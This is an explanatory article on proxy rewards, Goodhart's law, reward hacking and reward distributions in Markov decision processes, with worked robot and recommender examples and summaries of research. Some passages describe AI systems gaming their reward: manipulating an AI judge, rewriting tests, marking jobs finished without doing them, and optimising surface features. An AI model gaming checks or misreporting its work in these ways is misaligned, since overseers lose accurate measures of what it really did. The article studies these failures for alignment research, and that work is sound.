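# Proxy Rewards, Goodhart's Law and Distributions over Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes

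## Markov decision processes, proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program or a robot learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. A reward function sets how much each situation is worth, and in the theory it is the agent's entire goal. People find it very hard to write down a function that captures what they want, so they write a rough score instead, or fit one to data. The score matches what they want in ordinary situations but not elsewhere. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, therefore treat the reward function as uncertain and work with a probability distribution over many possible reward functions.

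Almost all of this work models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), and a small example is enough to show an MDP's parts.

### A robot in three rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a study. In the terms of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the robot is the agent and everything outside it is the environment. The states of this Markov decision process (MDP) are the three rooms, and the actions are to stay or to drive to another room. For each room and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of each room being next. A sticking door might make the drive to the study fail one time in ten, but in this example every drive succeeds, to keep the arithmetic short. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

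The reward function assigns each room a number, and the robot collects that number for every step it spends there. The engineer picks 0 for the hall, 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the study, because the study is the dustiest. The last component is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%.

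A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state, for instance "drive to the kitchen, and once there, stay". (Policies may also randomise.) The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the robot collects:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting room, s₁ the next, and so on. Starting from the hall, the kitchen policy earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 9. Where chance enters, the same policy can earn different returns on different days, and the policy's value is the expected return.

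We can also compute the value room by room instead of step by step. The policy's visit distribution lists how often the policy puts the robot in each room, discounting later visits as before. Multiplying each entry by that room's reward and adding the results gives the value.

| Policy, starting in the hall | Hall visits | Kitchen visits | Study visits | Value with rewards 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
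| Stay in the hall | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Alternate between kitchen and study | 1 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 13.26 |
| Go to the study and stay | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

The visit distribution is not a probability distribution, despite its name, because its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define value as the dot product of visits and rewards. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, count visits to state–action pairs instead of states, call the list of visits an occupancy measure, and arrive at the same formula.

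For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the value, and averaging two reward functions averages the policy's two values. Karwowski and colleagues note that the visit distributions of all possible policies form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces and corners), and that every corner belongs to a policy that never randomises. Finding the best policy therefore means going as far as possible inside that solid in the direction set by the rewards. This is a linear programming problem, and some corner is always among the best points. A small change in the rewards usually leaves the best corner where it was, but occasionally it makes a completely different corner the best.

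### True reward and proxy reward

The engineer set the reward for a step of cleaning in the study at 2, not knowing that the owner of the flat keeps a manuscript in sorted piles on the floor there and would set it at −4. The function with −4 is the true reward, the one that represents what the robot's designer is trying to deliver. The function with 2 is the proxy reward, the one the robot actually gets. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the same distinction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their account, a true reward expresses the designer's preferences, which are too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

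A few domains need no proxy because the true reward is easy to write down. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other board. For most tasks the true reward is much harder to write down, and people build proxies for it in several ways.

The oldest method is to write a score by hand. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's score might be the number of unit tests its code passes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) divides the errors in hand-written scores into three types, following Pan and colleagues (2022). A misweighting error gives the right things the wrong relative weight, as when the cleaning robot's score includes noise at night but hardly counts it. In an ontological error, the score tracks a different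 quantity from the one people care about, such as the reading on a dust sensor instead of the cleanliness of the floor. A scope error leaves out part of the world, for example every room but the kitchen.

People can also learn a reward function from human choices. Someone repeatedly picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and researchers then train a neural network to assign rewards that would explain the picks. Van Roy sets out the usual model, which Christiano and colleagues made popular in 2017. The probability that a person prefers the first stretch is σ(return of the first − return of the second), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability is 50% when the returns are equal and about 88% when the first return is two points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

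Large language models get much of their final training this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method and two related ones, one that replaces the human judges with an AI model and one that replaces them with a program such as a maths checker. Each method has its own weakness. Human judges reward an authoritative tone, an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a program that checks only final answers does not check how the model reached them.

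Shaping bonuses are the third common source. An agent rewarded only at the end of a task may take a very long time to succeed by chance, so designers add small rewards for progress, such as points for keeping one's queen in chess. The queen matters to the player only as a means to winning, and Van Roy warns that such a proxy treats a means as an end. The same error can occur in a learned reward without anyone adding a bonus. A person shown two clips of a robot, one moving towards a treasure and one moving away, will prefer the first, although the robot reaches nothing in either clip. If a model is fitted on the assumption that people choose according to the rewards collected so far, it will assign reward to approaching the treasure in itself.

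### Goodhart's law

An imperfect proxy would be a minor problem if a higher proxy score always came with a somewhat higher true reward. The standard reason for doubting this is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985.

The Bank had asked Goodhart to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. The results, published in 1970, suggested that it was. The Bank used them as one argument for giving up direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relationship held. The new system began in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down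 within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change of system itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries at the time, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

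Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo attribute the shorter version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997 rather than to Goodhart.

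Both wordings are about a relationship that stops holding, and neither implies that the thing people care about gets worse. The reinforcement learning version is stronger. Karwowski and colleagues take it to mean that optimising the proxy at first improves the true objective and past some point makes it worse, as when students study harder under mild pressure but cheat when the pressure is severe. They find this pattern in many of their simulated environments, though far from all. The flat example shows it too. Going down the table, the four policies have proxy values of 0, 9, 13.26 and 18, but with −4 for the study, their true values are 0, 9, −12.3 and −36. A Goodhart failure, in this stricter sense, is any case in which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward.

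Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to run together:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. A coach who drafts players on height alone gets a tall team, and not the best one.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge pushed beyond its design limits reads too low, so its readings stop tracking wind damage.
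- *Causal*: acting on the measure, or on something linked to it, breaks the connection that made it informative. A teacher who changes the grades has not taught anybody anything.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These categories apply fairly directly to AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of the causal type. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a learned reward may favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The same paper classifies a system's manipulation of its own proxy during training as adversarial, and describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do this. But in 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating the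 judge and rewriting the tests among the typical patterns.

The regressional mechanism differs from the others. Suppose the measured score is the true goal plus independent noise, and the goal and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. The best estimate of the goal is then half the score. The option with the top score will on average fall short of that score, but it is still the best choice because halving every score doesn't change their order. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that this is Goodhart's law. That objection is right for normal noise if Goodhart's law requires more optimisation to make things worse, but it does not hold for every kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same goal-plus-noise model and finds that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's,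 so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

The halving is an application of Bayes' rule, in which the score shifts a prior belief about the goal only as far as the score's reliability warrants. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat for this reason ("just use Bayes!"). Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp. Bayes' rule can still help with them, but only if the prior gives some weight to the possibility that the proxy is badly wrong in cases nobody has checked. When the whole reward function is unknown, that prior is a distribution over reward functions.

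### Two candidates instead of one

If we remove the rewards from the flat example but keep the rooms, actions, transitions and discount factor, we get what Turner and colleagues call a rewardless MDP. A reward function for three rooms is a list of three numbers, and a reward distribution is a probability distribution over such lists. A single known reward function is the special case in which one list has probability 1.

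Suppose there is an 80% chance that the engineer's rewards (0, 1, 2) are right and a 20% chance that something delicate is on the study floor, which would make the right rewards (0, 1, −4). These two reward functions are the support of the distribution, meaning the candidates it does not rule out. The 80% could describe the agent's uncertainty about what its designer wants, as in the model of Marklund and colleagues, or an outside observer's uncertainty about what some agent will pursue, which is one use Turner and colleagues intend. The observer's uncertainty has nothing to do with proxies going wrong.

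A robot that took the proxy at face value would go to the study. Staying there is worth 18 under the first candidate reward function and −36 under the second, for an expected value of 7.2, while cleaning the kitchen is worth 9 under both. A robot that weighs both candidates therefore cleans the kitchen, even though the proxy is probably right.

Because value is linear in reward, a robot would make the same choice if the two candidates were averaged into a single reward function, which gives 0 for the hall, 1 for the kitchen and 0.8 for the study. An ordinary reward function is therefore enough if the robot has to commit itself now, will never learn more, and cares only about the average. Part of the benefit of keeping the distribution is that it shows how much the robot would gain by finding out which candidate is true. A robot that learned this before setting off would go to the study four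 times in five and to the kitchen otherwise, for an average of 16.2 instead of 9. Asking the owner is thus worth up to 7.2 points, which can't be calculated from the mean reward alone.

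## Why optimising a proxy reward can lower the true reward

Training an agent on a proxy changes which states it visits, and the true reward falls when the new visits are worth less than the ones they replace. Suppose an agent can idle, work, or take a shortcut by marking a job as finished without doing it. The proxy reward is 1 for both work and the shortcut, because both produce the same entry in the engineer's log. The true reward is 1 for work and −1 for the shortcut, because somebody has to find the unfinished job and do it. With a discount factor of 5/6, every policy's discounted visits add up to 6.

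| Policy | Idle visits | Work visits | Shortcut visits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly work | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Mostly shortcut | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |

Switching from idling to mostly working replaces five idle visits with four work visits and one shortcut visit, so both rewards rise. Switching from mostly working to the shortcut-heavy policy replaces one idle visit and three work visits with four more shortcut visits, which raises the proxy reward by 1 but lowers the true reward by 7. Anyone who had tested the proxy only on idling and mostly working would have found it reliable.

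### The geometry of a drop

Karwowski and colleagues explain such drops in true reward using the polytope of visit distributions, in which each reward function is a direction. They measure the distance between two reward functions by the angle between their directions, after removing the parts of each function that cannot affect the choice of policy. For instance, adding 1 to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy equally. At 0° the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in reverse.

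Suppose that training follows the path of steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope this path runs parallel to the proxy, and the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and has to turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and the same can happen each time the path hits another face.

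The three policies above can serve as an illustration if we treat them as the corners of the polytope, which is then a triangle. Starting from idling, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add work and shortcut visits in equal amounts. This path meets the opposite edge at 0.57 idle visits and 2.71 each of work and shortcut, then slides along the edge to the shortcut-heavy corner. Whether the slide does harm depends on what a shortcut visit is really worth:

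| True reward of a shortcut visit | Angle between proxy and true reward | True reward on reaching the edge | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90° | 0 | −4 |
| −0.5 | 79° | 1.36 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 60° | 2.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 4.07 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 5° | 5.16 | 5.5 |

The drop shrinks as the angle decreases and disappears below about 14°, where a shortcut is worth at least three quarters as much as work. In the top row, the true reward never rises because this path bypasses the mostly-work policy. The same two reward functions can therefore make the true reward rise and then fall, or only fall, depending on the path training takes.

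Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. As the angle between the path and the direction of the proxy reward grows, a proxy gain implies less about the true reward. They use this to explain why heavier optimisation is riskier.

### How often it happens

To see how common drops are, the same paper simulates four families of small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip off, randomly generated MDPs with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other.

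They needed a dial for optimisation pressure and tried two. One adds a bonus for acting randomly and gradually shrinks the bonus. The other makes the agent choose actions with probabilities that depend on their long-run value, and gradually sharpens its preference for the best ones. If α is the size of the bonus, or the amount of blurring on the other dial, the pressure is e^(−α), which runs from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for full optimisation. They then rescaled each reward function so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The published version of Karwowski and colleagues defines the size of the drop as

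highest true reward at any pressure − true reward at full pressure.

The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and small drops were much more common than large ones. In the other cases, about four in five, the agent could fully optimise the proxy reward without losing true reward, though its final policy may still have been much worse than the best one. Drops tended to be larger when the angle was wider, with a correlation of 0.29. They were also slightly larger when the discount factor was near 1, and the number of states made no detectable difference.

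The 19.3% rate applies to this particular way of drawing reward functions, and designers don't write proxies by mixing random numbers into the true reward. A commenter on the online summary by Karwowski and colleagues noted that, on the geometric account, drops are the general case, because two reward functions picked uniformly at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly always about 90° apart. But the commenter called that way of picking them "an extremely dubious assumption". The mixing partly answers this objection, since it produces a range of angles, but designers' mistakes are probably not random in this way either. Hand-made proxies are closer to practice. Pan and colleagues built some for nine settings, and according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), optimising the proxy led to failures in five of them. Nine settings is a small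 sample, and Pan's team chose the proxies in order to study failure.

### Stopping before the drop

If the danger comes from the later stretches of the path, an obvious remedy is to stop early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when. Suppose the engineer is confident that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop as soon as

(proxy gain of the next step) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × (length of the proxy direction).

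Below that threshold, further training would lower the reward under at least one reward function within the angle θ. In the triangle, moving to the edge gives the largest possible gain per unit of distance, and moving along the edge gives only 24% as much. Since 0.24 is the sine of 14°, an engineer who allows for an angle of more than 14° stops at the edge.

As long as θ really is an upper bound, the true reward cannot fall before training stops, and the rule eliminated every drop in the simulations. The price is pessimism. The rule halts training when a single candidate would lose, even if nearly all the others would gain. In the last row of the table, an engineer who allowed for 30° would stop at 5.16 instead of going on to 5.5. In the simulations the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random MDPs, where the median loss was close to zero, to about 44% on the cliff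 grids. (The paper also has a method that looks for the best worst case among all policies, not just those on one path.)

Another commenter worried that the rule would stop a Mario player before the first obstacle. Rewarding movement to the right initially also raises the chance of falling into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would count as a candidate that further training might lower. A reply pointed out that the bound on the angle, θ, excludes reward functions so opposed to the proxy. That is right, but the rule then depends entirely on the bound, and if θ is too small the agent can do as badly as with no rule. One could estimate θ by consulting experts on the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a version that gathers better information whenever the path reaches a point where the candidate rewards conflict. They prove that it ends at the best policy under the true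 reward if that information becomes accurate enough. In their 2026 work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues limit the agent's capability instead of its training.

### Hackable pairs

Nobody would need to stop early if the proxy could never mislead. Skalse and colleagues ask when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

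J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' values under the two reward functions. The mostly-work and mostly-shortcut policies are such a pair. If no two policies fit the description, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

One example is a robot that may clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, but one that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single included room.

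Even that tolerance disappears once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.6 under both the true reward and the proxy that omits the kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns 1 under the true reward but 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Randomised policies fill the polytope, so if two reward directions differ, a small step to another available policy can raise one reward and lower the other. Such a step is still possible if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

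With a finite set of policies, one can usually find a proxy that gives two policies equal value when their true values differ, but never reverses the true order of any pair. To construct it, one rotates the true reward's direction until some pair of policies first has equal values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. The construction fails if all the visit distributions lie on one straight line, because any two reward functions that are not constant along that line rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite order. The same paper extends the definition to agents that have the right reward function but plan with the wrong transition probabilities. Such an agent can also prefer the worse of two policies, and on large policy sets this possibility is again essentially unavoidable.

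The theorem on randomised policies is about what could happen, and its standard for calling a pair of reward functions unhackable is extremely strict. An angle of 1° makes a pair hackable, yet in the triangle no drop occurs below 14°. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the plates dirty, even though training a dishwasher is not a realistic way to reach that policy.

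### What the proxy leaves out

In the attic example, the robot chose the wrong rooms because its proxy left something out. The loss can be far larger when the things the proxy measures compete for resources with the things it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but a shared constraint limits them all.

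"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources to those two raises utility at first, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still increase, so optimisation continues. If no attribute can go below 0, it ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07, the other two at 0, and a utility of 14.1.

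In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, whether the loss is unlimited depends on the set of feasible states that reach a given level of utility. If this set is bounded for every level, meaning that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or bad, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some level, there is an incomplete proxy that avoids this unlimited loss. When the set is bounded, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue, for example, adds less utility than the last, while the well-being sacrificed for it becomes more valuable.

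This result covers every incomplete proxy in the model, however well chosen, so it is much stronger than an existence result. The model may not fit real systems well, because it assumes that the robot optimises without end and that every attribute uses up some of the shared resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that gains on a suitable proxy raise the true reward if the robot keeps the omitted attributes constant. Small steps also raise it if the robot wastes nothing and a person keeps replacing the proxy with whatever matters most at the moment.

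Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a similar model in which an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. The agent gives a measured dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation, w its true weight, and λ the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. An unmeasured dimension gets only (1 − λ)w, so the agent neglects it. Wang and Huang prove that the agent's allocation of effort falls short of the best possible one, and they call this result inevitable. The result is weaker than that wording suggests, because the agent may still do far better than an untrained one. The model also excludes effort that improves two dimensions at once, which is often how unmeasured quality comes about.

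Their point about tools is more worrying. Any two tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, evaluators will check a shrinking share of these interactions.

### Rare and enormous errors

An error in the proxy reward that is tiny on average can still dominate training if it is occasionally huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in language models, where the standard precaution is to penalise drift from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The paper models the proxy as true utility plus an error and examines how true utility changes as training raises the proxy.

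The effect of a KL penalty depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A new policy could produce outputs with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. That raises the average proxy score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Producing errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000 gives at least the same gain with a divergence of about 0.001. The penalty can therefore become negligible while the proxy grows without limit, and the average utility hardly changes because nearly all outputs are the same as before. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10, whatever the threshold.

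Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic, but in their theorems the trained model is neither better nor worse than the original. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility, and the utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough makes the utility as high as one likes.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found scores that looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best input from this search 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are evidence against the heavy-tailed failure in those two models, but not evidence that the models were safe to optimise. The reassuring theorem applies only if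 errors are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not.

### Means mistaken for ends

The errors so far could be of almost any kind. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study how much harm can come from rewarding a means as if it were an end. Their example has three states, which can be thought of as ordinary research, drafting a grant application, and receiving the grant. Ordinary research has reward 0, drafting −1 and the grant 20. Suppose a call for applications comes up once every 100 steps on average, and the researcher returns to ordinary research after receiving a grant.

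Applying whenever possible earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. If the proxy gives drafting a reward of 1 instead of −1, drafting forever without submitting anything earns 1 a step under the proxy, while applying and winning earns only 0.21. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore never stops drafting, and its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest average any policy can have.

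The true reward and the proxy differ in only one state here, but a smaller difference can cause the same failure. Marklund and colleagues mix a fixed share of each state's value (the reward the person can expect from there on) into its reward. They prove that, however small the share, an agent that is optimal for this mixed reward ends up drafting forever if the grant is large enough and the calls are rare enough. The theorem applies only to this three-state environment. They expect similar trouble wherever the good states are hard to revisit and the unpleasant but useful ones are easy to stay in, but leave a general theorem to future work.

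Reward learning can produce this error, as with the clips of the robot and the treasure. If people compare single steps by where each one leads, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, it is a blend of reward and value, and in the three-state example optimising such a blend is enough to lower the true reward.

### Good predictions on the wrong states

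John Wentworth raised a more fundamental objection to Karwowski and colleagues' geometry. In a comment on their summary, he said that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true reward in every state, each policy's value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best policy for the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most twice that. (With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, this allows a loss of 2, which may be large.) In Wentworth's view, the famous failures happen when the proxy stops being even approximately right. In the cobra story, for instance, the count of dead snakes no longer even roughly measured pest control once people bred them.

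One of the paper's authors largely agreed. The angle θ gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas people judge a proxy by the few they have seen. Two reward functions can therefore look similar on those few but have a large angle between them. This makes the early-stopping rule harder to use, because the familiar cases are a poor guide to θ.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough average error on the training data guarantees that a learned reward function will produce a good policy. It also proves that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can stay within that level and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best policy. This can happen because the optimised policy goes to states that the data hardly cover, where even a gross error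 adds little to the average. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a learned reward function by the true reward of the policy it leads to, not by its predictions on reference data.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to check by hand. A language model gives one of three answers:

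| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary output, the correlation between proxy reward and quality is about 0.88, which most people would consider excellent. But the worst answer, C, has the highest proxy reward, so fully optimising the proxy makes the model give C every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

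Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of case, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimising it yields less true reward than that policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It is also closer to what a designer wants to know, because it excludes misorderings that don't lower the true reward below the reference policy's. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw's team proposes subtracting a penalty that grows as the agent's visit distribution moves away from the reference policy's. In the example, this would discourage a model that used to give answer C one time in fifty from giving it every time.

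In practice, training on a proxy can also fail without lowering the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, and every surface feature changed as the model's developers intended. The true reward, which depended on whether the answers were correct, stayed near zero. In the second half of training, it averaged 0.03, while the proxy averaged 1.02.

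## Whose uncertainty a reward distribution describes

The probabilities in a reward distribution may describe the uncertainty of a robot, its designer or a bystander. Papers on reward distributions nearly all use the same notation, so if the study is given an 80% chance of being worth 2 and a 20% chance of being worth −4, we can't tell from those numbers who is unsure, or about what. At least four meanings are in use, and a distribution that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

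| Distribution | Who holds it | What they are unsure about | What would change it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's belief | The agent | What its designer wants | The designer's choices, orders and corrections | What should the agent do now? |
| Designer's uncertainty | The designer | Which reward function expresses the designer's own preferences | More time to think and work through cases | How good is a design likely to be? |
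| Analyst's forecast | An outside observer | Which reward function an agent will optimise | The agent's code, training and behaviour | What will the agent probably do? |
| Task spread | Whoever trains the agent | Which tasks people will give it later | A list of those tasks | How well prepared is the agent? |

An agent's belief is a set of numbers in its program, which the program revises as it receives evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an assistance game, a model in which an agent serves a person whose reward function it does not know. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, which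 is worth 50, while 90 of one item is worth 45 on average. If it then sees the person make two paperclips, and assumes that people make what they value more, θ must be above 0.5. The average θ is then 0.75, and 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average.

The evidence can also be a dataset of the person's preferences, as in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Either way, the update requires a model of how people choose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

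An analyst can use a reward distribution to forecast an agent's reward function without assuming that anyone wants anything. Turner and colleagues describe their distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", where "our" refers to people observing the agent from outside.

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a reward distribution often describes the range of tasks an agent might be given, rather than uncertainty about someone's hidden preference. The agent trains in an environment without any reward and is then expected to perform a task as soon as someone supplies the reward function. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, explains why a distribution over tasks helps with this training. The agent can keep only a short summary of each reward function, so it has to treat some tasks alike, and the best way to group them depends on which tasks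 are likely. One of Ollivier's priors is white noise, which draws every state's reward independently. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) mixes single goals, linear functions and small random neural networks, and calls the mixture "a design choice".

### One robot, four distributions

Suppose an engineer builds the cleaning robot for their own flat. They type in the original rewards, including 2 for the study, and can read those numbers on the screen. They also know there are papers on the study floor, but they haven't worked out how much they would mind if the wheels disturbed the papers. After a minute's thought, they settle on the 80:20 split between 2 and −4.

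An analyst who has read the code, and trusts the robot to optimise it, gives probability 1 to the coded rewards and predicts that the robot will go to the study. The engineer can make the same forecast while remaining at 80:20 about what they want. There is no contradiction, because the forecast is about the robot and the 80:20 is about the engineer. (With a trained neural network, the analyst might stay unsure even after reading the code, since such agents sometimes pursue goals other than the one they were trained on.)

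The agent's belief depends on how the engineer built it. A robot that takes its rewards literally is certain of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a robot that treats the coded rewards only as evidence about what the designer wants. Such a robot might end up with a belief of 95:5. The engineer may also plan to have the robot wait for parcels in one of the three rooms as a later task, with a probability of one third for each room. That distribution would stay the same if the papers turned out to be precious.

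Mixing these up leads to errors. If we used the engineer's 80:20 as a forecast, we would give the literal robot a 20% chance of staying out of the study, when the chance is zero. If we used the analyst's certainty to assess the robot, we would value its trip to the study at 18 instead of 7.2.

### Specification uncertainty

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the engineer's kind of doubt "specification uncertainty" and contrasts it with "empirical uncertainty", which comes from missing facts. A designer with no empirical uncertainty about an environment could, given enough time, write its transition probabilities as a program in a language such as Python. But writing the program is hard work, and the designer doesn't know beforehand what the program will be, a bit like not knowing the answer to a long sum before doing it.

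Marklund and colleagues allow both kinds of uncertainty about the environment and its present state. They allow only specification uncertainty about the true reward, because they assume that people could write down their own preferences given enough time. Whether this division works depends on how detailed the states are. An engineer who doesn't know whether there are papers on the floor is missing a fact. If the model's states include the papers, this can be represented as uncertainty about the state, but in a model with only three rooms it can only be represented as uncertainty about the reward.

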